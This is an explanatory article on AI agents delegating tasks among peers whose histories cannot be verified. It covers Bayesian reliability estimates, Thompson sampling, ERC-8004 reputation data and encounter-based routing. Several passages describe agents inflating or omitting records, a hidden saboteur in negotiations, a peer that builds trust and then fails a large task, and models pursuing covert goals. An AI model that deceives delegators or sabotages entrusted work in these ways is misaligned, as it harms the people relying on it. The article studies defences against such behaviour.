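# Delegating tasks among AI agents whose interaction histories cannot be verified

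## The delegation decision and what the delegator cannot check

In delegation between AI agents, one agent, the delegator, hands a task to another, the delegate. An AI agent here is a machine learning model, today usually a large language model, together with the software that manages its memory and lets it use tools. For example, a travel-planning agent might delegate a visa question to a specialist agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as splitting up work and also transferring authority and responsibility, setting the limits of the delegate's role and having some way to establish trust. It mostly leaves aside tasks simple enough for an ordinary subroutine.

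Many agent systems have a single developer, who writes the delegator and all the delegates and can inspect any of them. In an open network, the agents belong to different owners. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, a survey of such networks, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the participants share no identity provider, audit mechanism or reputation system, and can join and leave at any time. Tomašev and colleagues list four options for an agent that needs a task done there. It can do the task itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, go to an outside agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with.

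To choose among outside agents, the delegator needs to estimate how good each one is. It cannot inspect them, and their owners write their advertisements. An agent may advertise a strong model and run a weaker one, as Zhu and colleagues note, and good results on a narrow benchmark may not carry over to long, loosely specified tasks. The delegator therefore has to rely on past performance. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), people delegate in much the same way, based on abilities they infer from earlier experience. The paper also raises the question of how far success at one task should count towards another. Counting only identical tasks leaves almost no data, while counting every task could lead the delegator to assign legal translation to an agent because it was good at arithmetic.

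### Trust, reputation and who saw what

An interaction history is a record of whom an agent has dealt with, what they did together and how it turned out. The delegator's first-hand record is the part of this history that it observed itself. A reported history comes from another agent, which may be describing its own interactions or those of a different agent.

First-hand records of a peer's behavior are better evidence than other agents' opinions, but they are scarcer. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which each agent runs a local "watchdog" that judges what arrives from every peer, a design borrowed from ad-hoc networks of communicating devices. The watchdog ties an agent's opinion of a peer to evidence the agent can check locally. Learning only in this way is slow in an open network, so the system also draws on other agents'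 opinions.

The case for pooling experience is strongest when many agents use the same outside service, since each would otherwise have to discover its faults separately. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built Cairn, a service where agents rate tools, data sources and one another. They distinguish memory private to one agent, memory shared within one organisation, and community memory, whose contributors have no common source of trust. They also distinguish the outcome of an interaction from its rating, which is testimony and may not match what happened.

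Trust is the delegator's own belief that a given delegate will do a given task as intended, while reputation is the shared record or a score computed from it. In the usual reputation system, as Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd describe it, parties rate each other after a transaction, and the combined ratings help others decide whether to deal with them. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish trust from reputation, but they use "trust" for both the delegator's degree of belief and the private threshold that a delegate has to clear. These two senses are worth separating because the belief concerns the delegate, whereas the threshold depends on what is at stake. Castelfranchi and Falcone separated them when writing about trust among artificial agents well before language models. In their account, the decision depends on a degree of trust, an estimate of risk and a personal threshold for accepting risk.

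### The decision in numbers

An agent A can do a task itself or delegate it to another agent. If A does the task itself, it gains 3 for certain. If A delegates, it gains 10 if the task succeeds and loses 10 if it fails. When the chance of success is *p*, A's expected gain from delegating is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10, which exceeds 3 only when *p* is above 0.65.

The general form, for a gain *g*, a loss *l* and a value *s* of doing it oneself, is

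*p* > (*s* + *l*) / (*g* + *l*).

The threshold therefore depends on the task. If A lost 30 instead of 10 when the delegate failed, A would need a success chance above 0.825, and a delegate good enough for the original task might not be good enough for this one.

A is choosing among agents B, C and D. B has done ten tasks for A and succeeded in eight. C has done three and succeeded in all of them. D has never worked for A but claims 40 successes in 40 tasks elsewhere. A does not know their true success rates.

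| Option | What A has to go on | True success rate | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 10, first-hand | 0.8 | 6 |
| C | 3 of 3, first-hand | 0.7 | 4 |
| D | 40 of 40, D's own report | 0.4 | −2 |
| A does the task itself | – | – | 3 |

One more agent, X, is not a candidate for the task. X has dealt with both B and D, so it could tell A something about each of them, truthfully or not.

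### Four things A may be unable to check

A history is unverifiable when the delegator cannot establish, with an acceptable amount of resources, whether it is true and complete. Delegating to B is worth 3 more to A than doing the work itself, so a check that uses resources worth more than 3 on every task would outweigh that benefit. D's record of "40 of 40" could mislead A in four ways, and a check that catches one of them may miss the rest.

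ERC-8004, a protocol launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives AI agents shared registries on public blockchains, which are ledgers that anyone can read and that are very hard to alter. One registry holds identities, another holds clients' feedback, and a third is for independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every identity and feedback event on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, including more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records. These were the protocol's first months and most registrations were placeholders, so the figures may be a poor guide to a mature market.

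D's forty tasks may never have happened. Under ERC-8004, any account except the agent's own owner or operator can post feedback on an agent without showing that the two ever dealt with each other. A reviewer can attach a proof of payment or a reference to a task, but Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of the feedback on Ethereum had neither, as did 99.3% on Base and practically all of it on BNB Smart Chain. Genuine clients may not have bothered to attach either, so they also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the type that agents there commonly use. Only 6.2% had, though free services and other ways of paying would leave no such trace. Still, a newcomer reading these records has very little evidence of which reviewers were really clients.

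Suppose instead that all forty tasks took place. An agent with D's true success rate would have succeeded in about sixteen of them, and the other twenty-four may be failures that someone recorded as successes. Whether A can find this out depends on the kind of task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that database fields, test results and transaction receipts can give evidence independent of an agent's own account, whereas a goal like making a document accurate generally cannot be checked with a single test. If the agent that did the work is also its only judge, it may rationalise what it did. A digital signature can show which output an agent released, but *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that it cannot establish that the output was benign.

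Honest ratings can also be hard to interpret because ERC-8004 lets reviewers choose their own scale. Xiong and colleagues found that the 19 Ethereum ratings labeled "review" had a median of 4 and an interquartile range of 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

Suppose the forty successes are all genuine. At a success rate of 0.4, an agent that does a hundred tasks will succeed in about forty, so D may have left out the sixty failures. This misreporting by omission is harder to catch than fabrication, which would mean inventing tasks. A could find a real client and a real payment behind every entry in D's history and still overestimate D's success rate. ERC-8004 gives partial protection, because withdrawing feedback only flags it and leaves the original visible. But clients don't have to post feedback, and most of the work happens off the blockchain,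 where nobody else can see it.

Even when no one hides records, a search can also fail to find them. When Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search, the service an agent had used appeared in the top five results in only 34% of cases where that service's ratings were mostly bad, compared with 72% for the other services. Reports of failure tend to resemble task descriptions less than reports of success do, so the search misses them more often. Finding no complaints in Cairn is therefore weaker evidence that a service is reliable than an agent might think.

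Finally, the history may be true and complete but belong, in effect, to a different agent. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token and feedback attaches to the token, so whoever acquires it also acquires the ratings. Even without a sale, an owner can replace the model behind an agent and keep the name, perhaps with no intent to deceive. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed their behaviour substantially from one version to the next, so a service can drift without notice under the same name. *Governable Individuals* (2026), on agents that keep learning after deployment, describes what goes wrong with registered identifiers: "the name outlives the substrate it named". The reverse also occurs, when one owner runs many fake identities, known as Sybils.

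Even a history that passes on all four counts may be a poor guide. If D's tasks elsewhere were as hard as A's, an agent with a success rate of 0.4 would succeed forty times in a row only about once in 10^16 attempts, so either the claim is false or the tasks were much easier. Tomašev and colleagues warn of the second possibility, in which an agent builds its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Verification doesn't solve that problem because the record is accurate, so A would have to know what the tasks were.

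### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists have long studied this situation as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to an agent (here, the delegate) who knows things the principal does not and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this framework to systems of language-model agents and identifies two separate difficulties.

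Hidden information, or adverse selection, arises before the task is delegated. The delegate may know how good it is while the delegator does not, and a poor delegate gains by passing for a good one. In the standard example, used-car buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a defective one will pay only for average quality, which drives the owners of sound cars out of the market and lowers the average further. Something similar could happen among agents. If any agent can freely claim 40 successes in 40 tasks, one that honestly reports 8 in 10 looks bad.

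Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises after the handover, when the delegator cannot see how much effort the delegate makes. Rauba and colleagues use the example of a gold miner. Hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds. A rich find is worth $2,000 to the employer and a poor one $500. Under a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A bonus of $100 for a rich find makes hard work worthwhile to the miner and raises that profit to about $1,433. The employer doesn't need to watch the miner, but does need to see the gold to know when the bonus is due. If A cannot tell whether a task succeeded, it cannot base a bonus on success.

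Rauba and colleagues explain that language-model agents have plenty of private information. A sub-agent has read things that its supervisor has not, its parameters are practically unreadable, and it often composes its explanation for a decision afterwards. Researchers disagree more about whether such agents also have conflicting aims. Rauba and colleagues cite recent experiments in which models pursued covert goals as evidence that they do. Tomašev and colleagues know of similar experiments but still think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they expect this to change once agents act for different users and organisations. This disagreement matters less in an open network, because D's owner earns money from the tasks D receives and so has enough motive to inflate D's history, whatever goals the model itself may have.

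Past records mainly provide evidence about hidden information. They help less against a delegate that works well until it has a good reputation and then stops trying. *MiniRep* (2026) examines whether reputation from past performance can guide decisions at all when agents adapt their behaviour or coordinate. In the example, the success rates are fixed, so A's only difficulty is hidden information.

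### What is left without a verifiable history

*Intelligent AI Delegation* largely assumes these difficulties away by defining reputation as "the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability". Tomašev and colleagues suggest several ways to build such a history, including a tamper-proof ledger of completed tasks and signed credentials from other agents. After verifying a piece of work, the delegator gives the delegate a signed receipt, which becomes part of the delegate's permanent record. To make verification possible, the delegator keeps dividing a task until it can check the result of each piece.

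In the framework, an agent's reputation helps determine whether it gets the task, and also determines how much freedom it has afterwards. Agents with a low standing work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a high standing operate with minimal intervention. A delegator misled by a false history therefore picks a worse delegate and then watches it less closely. Tomašev and colleagues list false feedback, fake identities and collusion among the threats to their scheme, but the defences they offer depend on somebody being able to verify the work or vouch for the identity.

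In practice, ERC-8004 falls far short of this. Its registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains when Xiong and colleagues finished collecting data. They also flagged reviewers who appeared to be coordinating under fake identities. After they discarded that feedback, 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum had no feedback left, compared with 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that if an agent turns such a reputation score directly into a payment decision, nothing in the reputation mechanism limits how much the agent can lose.

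A was a party to its ten dealings with B and its three with C, so it knows that they took place and that it has left none out. It also knows how they turned out, to the extent that it could judge the results. It cannot be sure that B is still the same agent it dealt with. Anything X reports about B or D is testimony, as are D's forty successes, and A may weigh or ignore it. A can also decline to delegate and take its 3. A's own evidence covers only thirteen tasks, and on averages alone C, with 3 out of 3, ranks above B, which is in fact the better delegate.

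## Estimating a peer's reliability from one's own dealings

Suppose A uses only its first-hand record and ignores X's opinions and D's claim of 40 successes. After each task, A notes which peer did the work, what kind of task it was and whether the peer succeeded. When a new task arrives, A uses each peer's record to estimate its chance of success and compares the highest estimate with the threshold for that task. If the estimate is high enough, A delegates the task to that peer. Otherwise, A does the work itself.

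### From a record to an estimate

The raw success rate is unreliable when a record is short. C's rate would be 100% after three tasks, and D has no rate because it has never worked for A. Bayesian estimation avoids both problems by starting from a prior, a distribution that describes what A believes about a peer's success rate *p* before seeing any results. The simplest is the uniform prior, which makes every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely.

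If the tasks are independent, a peer with success rate *p* produces a particular sequence of *s* successes and *n* − *s* failures with probability *p*^*s* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*). Multiplying by a uniform prior leaves the shape of this curve unchanged, so after *n* tasks A's belief about *p* is proportional to it. The mean of that belief, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

An agent can estimate a peer's reliability from the *n* tasks it has delegated to that peer, *s* of which succeeded. If each task succeeds independently with the same unknown probability *p*, and the agent initially considers all values of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely, then the probability that the next task succeeds is ∫ *p*^(*s* + 1) (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*) d*p* / ∫ *p*^*s* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*) d*p* = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

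For C, with three successes in three tasks, the two integrals are 1/5 and 1/4, and their ratio is 4/5. The formula is equivalent to starting every peer's record with one success and one failure. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the formula in the eighteenth century. The curves are beta distributions, and the beta reputation system that Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed for electronic commerce is named after them.

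| Peer | First-hand record | Estimate | Expected gain at that estimate | True average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 10 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| D | none | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0 | −2 |

B and C both clear the threshold of 0.65, and A picks C. That costs it 2 per task on average compared with B.

The formula lowers C's estimate from 1 to 0.80, which still ranks C above B. An agent with C's true success rate of 0.7 succeeds at three out of three tasks about 34% of the time, and even an agent with a rate of 0.5 does so one time in eight. A is therefore uncertain about C. It puts 90% of its probability on rates between 0.47 and 0.99, compared with 0.53 to 0.92 for B, and gives C only a 64% chance of being the better of the two. A has far too little data to tell a rate of 0.8 from one of 0.7. The gap between the two observed rates would reach twice its standard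 error only after about 150 tasks with each peer.

With so few tasks, the ranking also depends on the prior. If A knew that agents in this market typically succeed about 60% of the time, it could start each peer with six successes in ten imaginary tasks instead of one in two. B's estimated reliability would then be 14/20 = 0.70 and C's would be 9/13 = 0.69, so A would choose B.

### How fast old records should lose weight

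The formula assumes that a peer's success rate never changes, so it is a static model in ElSalamouny's (2009) terms. Peers can change, so A may want to give recent tasks more weight. A common method is to multiply the counts of earlier successes and failures by a forgetting factor each time a new result comes in. Some protocols for routing messages between mobile devices discount older records in a similar way.

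With a factor of 0.9, the order of B's results matters. If its two failures were its first two tasks, its estimate becomes 0.79, which is also C's estimate from three successes. If they were its last two, B's estimate falls to 0.66, barely enough to get the work. Ageing helps when a peer has changed, but the success rates in the example are fixed, so it only discards information, and B's ten tasks count as about six and a half.

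A factor of 0.9 keeps the record below the equivalent of ten tasks, however long A and a peer work together, so A could never collect the roughly 150 it needs to tell B from C. The estimate also can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92, even for a peer that has never failed. If A lost 150 instead of 10 when a task failed, the threshold would be 0.96, and A could not delegate the task to anyone.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026, *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*) compared forgetting factors using the records of language-model agents that negotiated repeatedly with a hidden saboteur. The agents' scores ranked the saboteur last in 91.0% of assessments with a factor of 0.9, in 89.8% with no forgetting and in 86.5% with a factor of 0.5. Records are aged to account for peers that change, but the saboteur was the same party throughout, so the comparison provides little evidence about such peers.

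### How much other kinds of task should count

*Σ-Mem* (2026), which proposes a reliability memory for groups of language-model agents, points out that a peer reliable at mathematical reasoning may still fail at questions that require looking up facts. One solution is to give each record from a different kind of task a weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose six of B's ten tasks were translations, all successful, and four were visa questions, of which it got two right. A now has another visa question. Counting only visa questions gives B an estimate of 3/6 = 0.50, and A keeps the task. Counting translations at half weight gives 6/9 = 0.67, just enough to delegate. Counting everything equally gives the original 0.75. A's decision depends on how much weight it gives the translations, and A has almost no data to set that weight.

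More elaborate systems keep a separate estimate for each context. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, CADMAS-CTX, which also accounts for each estimate's uncertainty when it delegates. But if A sorted its thirteen tasks into five kinds, it would have fewer than three of each on average, spread over two peers.

### Trying a peer that is not the favourite

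For a single task, A should choose the peer with the highest estimated reliability, because A's expected gain depends only on the mean of its belief about each peer. When more tasks will follow, each result also improves A's later choices. A "greedy" rule, which always chooses the peer with the highest estimate, does not account for this benefit and can keep choosing a worse peer indefinitely.

A's mistake about C would probably not last. There is a 51% chance that C would fail at least one of its next two tasks, in which case A's estimate of C would fall to 0.67 or 0.71 and a greedy A would go back to B. Using a peer tends to correct an overestimate, but an underestimate can last forever because A stops using the peer and gets no new evidence about it. If B had failed its first two tasks, A's estimate of B would have been 0.25, and a greedy A would never have tried it again.

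Newcomers have the same problem from the start. Each begins at 0.50, below A's threshold of 0.65, so a greedy A never gives it a first task and its estimate of the newcomer never changes. A would pass over even a newcomer that succeeded 95% of the time, which would earn A an average of 9 per task, 3 more than B. If every delegator behaved like this, no newcomer could build a record, and each could offer only claims about work elsewhere, like D's.

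Thompson sampling avoids this by choosing at random in a way that reflects A's uncertainty. For each task, A does the following:

1. It draws one random value of *p* for each peer from its current belief about that peer.
2. It delegates to the peer with the highest draw, or does the task itself if no draw exceeds 0.65.
3. It records the result and updates its belief about the peer it used.

Say A draws 0.78 for B, 0.71 for C and 0.55 for D. It delegates to B, even though C has the higher estimate. If B succeeds, its record becomes 9 successes in 11 tasks and its estimate rises to 0.77. If B fails, its estimate drops to 0.69. Either way, A makes new draws for the next task.

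With the present records, A would choose C on about 56% of draws, B on 28% and D on 14%, and would keep the task on the remaining 2%. A sometimes chooses D because it knows nothing about D, so D's draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One failure would cut D's share to about 3%, and one success would raise it to 25%. A loses 8 on average each time it gives a task to D instead of B, so trying D is worthwhile only if enough tasks remain for A to use what it learns.

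Ageing also affects exploration. If A ages every peer's record after each task, its belief about a peer it has not used gradually spreads out again, so Thompson sampling will sometimes retry a peer that failed long ago. A greedy A still would not, because that peer's estimate only drifts back towards 0.50.

Another approach, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each peer's estimate and picks the peer with the highest total. The bonus is larger for peers with short records. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that also uses features such as how much a peer's answer differs from the agent's own. It measures regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best peer. If rewards depend linearly on those features, the rule's expected regret over *T* tasks grows no faster than √*T* log *T*, so the average loss per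 task shrinks towards zero. The paper also constructs a case in which greedy choice has regret proportional to *T*, so the average loss per task does not shrink towards zero.

### How language models choose and judge their peers

Language models explore badly on their own. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B delegate arithmetic questions to two peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. Each of the 30 runs had 50 rounds, and before every choice the model saw how often it had used each peer and the results. UCB mostly settled on the better peer while still trying the other. The language models usually stuck with one peer after the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

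In larger experiments by the same team, prompting models to balance exploration with sticking to good peers often gave worse results than choosing peers at random. The two-peer test used models that are now at least a year old, so newer ones may do better. But the draws and updates in Thompson sampling take only a few lines of code, so there is little reason to leave them to a language model.

Judging which peer has been reliable is a separate skill. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested it by showing a model five past questions with four peers' answers to each. One peer was always right and the other three always wrong. The history did not mark the correct answers, so the model had to work out who had been right.

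The method has two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and names the most trustworthy peer. In the second, it gets this judgment, a new question and the peers' answers, then answers the question itself. Because the first stage leaves out the new question, the model has to judge peers by their past answers instead of by how convincing they sound now.

Zhou and colleagues used the question sets MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which is harder and covers science. The table shows how often each model named the reliable peer when the peers gave their current answers without reasoning. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

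| Model | Trained on this task | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | yes | 96.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B | yes | 86.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no | 93.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | no | 98.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 97.8% | 92.5% |

The larger models did well on both sets. The two small ones, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did well only on the easier set. The 4-billion model did better than the 8-billion model on both sets, so size alone does not explain the results. The GPQA test had only 40 questions, so the 8-billion model's score of 40% is 16 correct identifications, compared with about 10 expected from guessing.

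Training used reinforcement learning, with one reward for naming the reliable peer and another for answering the new question correctly. Both small models got steadily better at identifying the reliable peer on GPQA. The 8-billion-parameter model's final-answer accuracy rose from 70.0% to 83.3% on MMLU-Pro and from 35.0% to 50.0% on GPQA, but the 4-billion-parameter model got two more questions right on GPQA and two fewer on MMLU-Pro.

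Separating the stages also mattered for training. When Zhou and colleagues used both rewards to train a still smaller model that saw the history and the new question together, it answered 62.2% of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 73.0% when they rewarded only correct answers. The model trained with both rewards had learned to pick the peer from cues in the current answers.

Comparing a five-out-of-five record with three records of zero is much easier than comparing B's record with C's. The small models' difficulty seems to have been in judging whether the old answers were correct, since they did far worse when the questions were harder. A has the same difficulty with any task whose result it can't judge, so its own record may list failures as successes even if no one has been dishonest.

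### Why accurate trust may not improve results

Sarker and colleagues tested whether agents make good use of accurate trust estimates. Five language-model agents negotiated over a project with five issues and four options for each. A deal needed four of the five votes, counting the proposer's. Every agent had private preferences and a minimum it would accept, and one agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. The same five met for 20 games, and the researchers repeated each series ten times.

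After every game, each agent updated its trust score for each of the others. In one version, the language model counted examples of good and bad faith, and a program turned the counts into a score using the (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula with forgetting. In the other two versions, the model calculated the score itself, either from a fixed list of measures or from criteria it chose. Only the scores carried over to the next game.

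The analysis focuses on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, because the other models either reached agreement almost every time or often accepted deals below their own minimum. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers among the honest agents, 82.5% to 100% of assessments ranked the saboteur last by the fifth game. The best method differed between the two models, but the formula was the only one that averaged above 89% in every condition.

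These scores significantly raised the rate of agreement only when agents also received explicit guidance on how to use trust when making proposals and voting. For Grok, scores with guidance raised agreement by 9 to 23 percentage points compared with no scores. Gemini's gains were much smaller and were not significant in the main setting.

The scores themselves needed little improvement, and the gains came from agents using them better. In the setting with one hard bargainer, Grok agents reached agreement in 35.5% of games with the formula's scores alone and in 66.0% when they also received the guidance. In the main setting, the corresponding gains were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance. Guidance combined with random scores, or with every score fixed at 0.5, brought no significant improvement over having no scores.

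Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the difference between what agents achieve and what they could achieve with the same scores. Many games failed because one honest agent that bargained hard joined the saboteur in voting against an acceptable deal. That agent had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that its own vote would therefore decide the outcome.

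Chu and colleagues found something similar when six agents answered questions after reading one another's answers. Only two of the agents held the relevant evidence, and an algorithm chose whom each agent consulted. When the algorithm started with saved records from earlier questions, consultation of other evidence holders rose by 4.9 percentage points for one model and 4.1 for another. The answers did not detectably improve for either model, so an agent can consult a well-informed peer and still fail to use what it learns.

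A's problem is simpler than either of these. Once A has an estimate, it only needs to compare that estimate with 0.65, which a program can do. If the delegate's work is the final result, there is also no later revision in which A could lose the benefit of a good choice. A could still lose that benefit if a language model made the final decision and treated the estimate as one consideration among many.

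### A good record before a large task

Nobody else can add false entries to A's first-hand record or remove true ones, but a peer can still influence the record through its own behaviour. Suppose a peer succeeds at all 20 small tasks A gives it. Without ageing, A's estimate of the peer's reliability is 21/22 = 0.95. A then has a task on which it would gain 100 if the peer succeeded and lose 1,000 if the peer failed, while doing the work itself would be worth 30. The threshold for delegating is 0.94, so A delegates. If the peer has been waiting for such a task in order to fail it, A loses five times what it gained from the 20 successes. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the estimate would be only 0.91 and A would keep the task. But if the possible loss were 500 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.88 and A would delegate even with ageing.

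This kind of reversal can badly mislead language models. When Zhou and colleagues changed their test so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer to the new question, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on GPQA fell from 97.5% to 35.0%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 85.0% to 75.0%. The researchers take the drop as evidence that the models were relying on the history, but acknowledge the risk of relying too much on peers that later fail.

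Having the model work out its own answer first gave some protection, raising Gemini's accuracy from 35.0% to 55.0% when all the peers were wrong. But a delegator that does this has to do the task it wanted to hand over. Checking the delegate's work may take less effort, and *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a test of how models rely on imperfect partners, notes that even a reliable partner's work may need checking when errors have serious consequences.

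A could also treat large tasks as a different kind of task and give small ones a quarter of their weight when estimating a peer's reliability on large ones. The peer's 20 successes would then count as five, its estimate would be 6/7 = 0.86, and A would keep the large task. An honest peer with the same record would also lose the work, because A would have no first-hand evidence to tell the two peers apart.

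## Encounter-based routing as a model for choosing delegates

From its thirteen tasks, A has learned a little about B and C and nothing about D. Portable devices that carry messages for one another face a similar choice whenever two of them come within radio range. Computer scientists have written complete rules for making this choice and tested them in simulations, where they can see what every device did. Under many of these rules, a device chooses carriers based on which devices those carriers have met, an approach called encounter-based routing.

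### Networks without a continuous path

On the internet, a chain of working links normally connects the sender to the receiver while a message travels. Where devices are few and their radios reach only tens of metres, such a chain may never exist. *Probabilistic Routing in Intermittently Connected Networks* (Lindgren, Doria and Schelén, 2004) gives the example of Saami reindeer herders in northern Sweden, whose summer camps have no fixed network. Relays on snowmobiles could carry messages in and out. The DakNet project connected villages in India and Cambodia with relays on buses and motorcycles.

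A device in such a network stores a message, carries it as its owner moves around, and passes it on when it meets another device. *Social-aware Opportunistic Routing* (Moreira and Mendes, 2013) calls this store-carry-and-forward. At each meeting, the device has to decide whether the other device would be a useful carrier.

Epidemic Routing, which Vahdat and Becker proposed in 2000, avoids having to choose which devices carry a message. Two devices that meet compare lists of the messages they hold, and each copies whatever it lacks. If storage and bandwidth were unlimited, no other method could deliver more messages or deliver them sooner, because copies would take every possible path, including the fastest. Real devices run out of storage and have to delete one message to make room for another. Choosing carriers is therefore useful only because each copy takes up storage and bandwidth that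 other messages could use.

### PRoPHET

The best-known way of choosing is PRoPHET, the Probabilistic Routing Protocol using History of Encounters and Transitivity. Lindgren, Doria and Schelén introduced it in a two-page note (2003), and the 2004 paper of the same title describes it in full. Each device keeps a delivery predictability, a number between 0 and 1, for every other device it knows about. *P*(A, B) is A's estimate of how likely it is to get a message to B. Three rules change these numbers, and a fourth uses them.

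Suppose A, B, C and D are now portable devices, and A has a message for a clinic that has a fixed device of its own. B has just passed the clinic for the first time, so it applies the meeting rule:

*P*(B, clinic) = *P*old + (1 − *P*old) × 0.75.

B's value rises from 0 to 0.75. A second meeting immediately afterwards would raise it to 0.94, since each meeting closes three quarters of the remaining gap to 1.

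Values fall when devices do not meet. If *k* units of time have passed since the last adjustment, the ageing rule is

*P*new = *P*old × 0.98^*k*.

Whoever sets up the network chooses the time unit to suit the expected delays. After 20 units without another visit to the clinic, B's value is 0.75 × 0.98^20 = 0.50.

B now meets A, and they exchange their lists of values. This is their first meeting, so *P*(A, B) becomes 0.75. A has a value of 0.10 for the clinic from some earlier contact. The transitivity rule raises this value, because A can now reach the clinic through B:

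*P*(A, clinic) = *P*old + (1 − *P*old) × *P*(A, B) × *P*(B, clinic) × 0.25
= 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.18.

Under the forwarding rule, A gives B a copy of the message if B's value for the destination is higher than A's. Here B's value is 0.50 and A's is 0.18, so B gets a copy. A keeps its copy while it has room, since it might later meet a better carrier or the clinic.

The protocol never checks delivery predictabilities against how many messages arrive, so they may not be accurate probabilities. A single meeting gives a value of 0.75 whether B visits the clinic daily or passed through once. This does little harm in routing because the forwarding rule only compares one value with another. It would matter a great deal if A used these values to decide whether to delegate a task, because A would then compare B's 0.50 with a threshold of 0.65.

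Some routing methods do use a threshold. Moreira and Mendes describe one by Song and Kotz that divides the past into equal periods and calculates the share in which two devices met. If B had met the clinic on six of the last ten days, its estimated chance of meeting it within the next day would be 0.6, and A would hand over the message only if that was high enough. This estimate is the raw success rate again, and it has the same weakness when the record is short.

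### Counting one meeting many times

The original transitivity rule has a fault that also affects agents that pass on one another's opinions. Suppose A and B stay side by side after their meeting, and their radios repeatedly disconnect and reconnect. Each reconnection counts as a new meeting, so A raises its value for the clinic because of B's, and B raises its own because of A's, even though neither device has been near the clinic in the meantime. If each device updates from the other's previous value and the values don't age between connections, ten connections take A from 0.10 to 0.84 and B from 0.50 to 0.86.

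Moreira and Mendes mention that the protocol's developers changed the calculation to deal with this "parking lot" problem. Lindgren, Doria and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Routing Protocol for Intermittently Connected Networks*, give the revised rules. A first meeting now sets the value at 0.5, because a device usually cannot tell a regular contact from a chance one. Each later meeting closes up to 0.7 of the gap to a ceiling of 0.99, and proportionally less if it comes sooner than the usual interval between meetings. The new transitivity rule takes whichever is larger, the old value or the value by way of the other device:

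*P*(A, clinic) = max(*P*old, *P*(A, B) × *P*(B, clinic) × 0.9).

A's value now cannot exceed 0.99 × 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45, and B's stays at 0.50, however often they reconnect. The recommended ageing factor also changed, from 0.98 to 0.999 per unit of time. A value of 0.5 falls to 0.1 after about 80 units with the old factor and about 1,600 with the new one. At 0.1, a device may discard the value and treat the other device as one it has never met. The 2012 specification recommends setting the factor so that this happens only after the two devices have gone without meeting for several times the usual delivery time.

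The same double counting could occur in delegation if A raised its estimate of D every time X repeated the same praise, and X then raised its own estimate because A's had gone up. The revised rule prevents this by taking the maximum, but it also leaves out the benefit of having separate routes. If B and X each had a separate way of reaching the clinic, A would have a better chance of getting a message there through one or the other than through B alone.

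### How well PRoPHET worked

Lindgren, Doria and Schelén compared PRoPHET with Epidemic Routing in a simulated area of 3,000 by 1,500 metres. The area had eleven communities and a gathering place, each with a fixed device. Each community was also home to five mobile devices. A mobile device at home went to the gathering place next with probability 0.8, and one that was away returned home with probability 0.9. Devices moved for 500 seconds to build up a history, then generated messages for 3,000 seconds. The simulation ran for another 8,000 seconds so that the messages could arrive.

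The experiments varied the storage space, the radio range and the number of hand-overs allowed per message, with five runs of each combination. PRoPHET delivered up to twice as many messages as Epidemic Routing and needed fewer transmissions. The advantage probably came from having fewer copies in circulation. Raising the limit from 3 hand-overs to 11 reduced deliveries, especially at the shorter radio range, apparently because copies that spread further displaced other messages.

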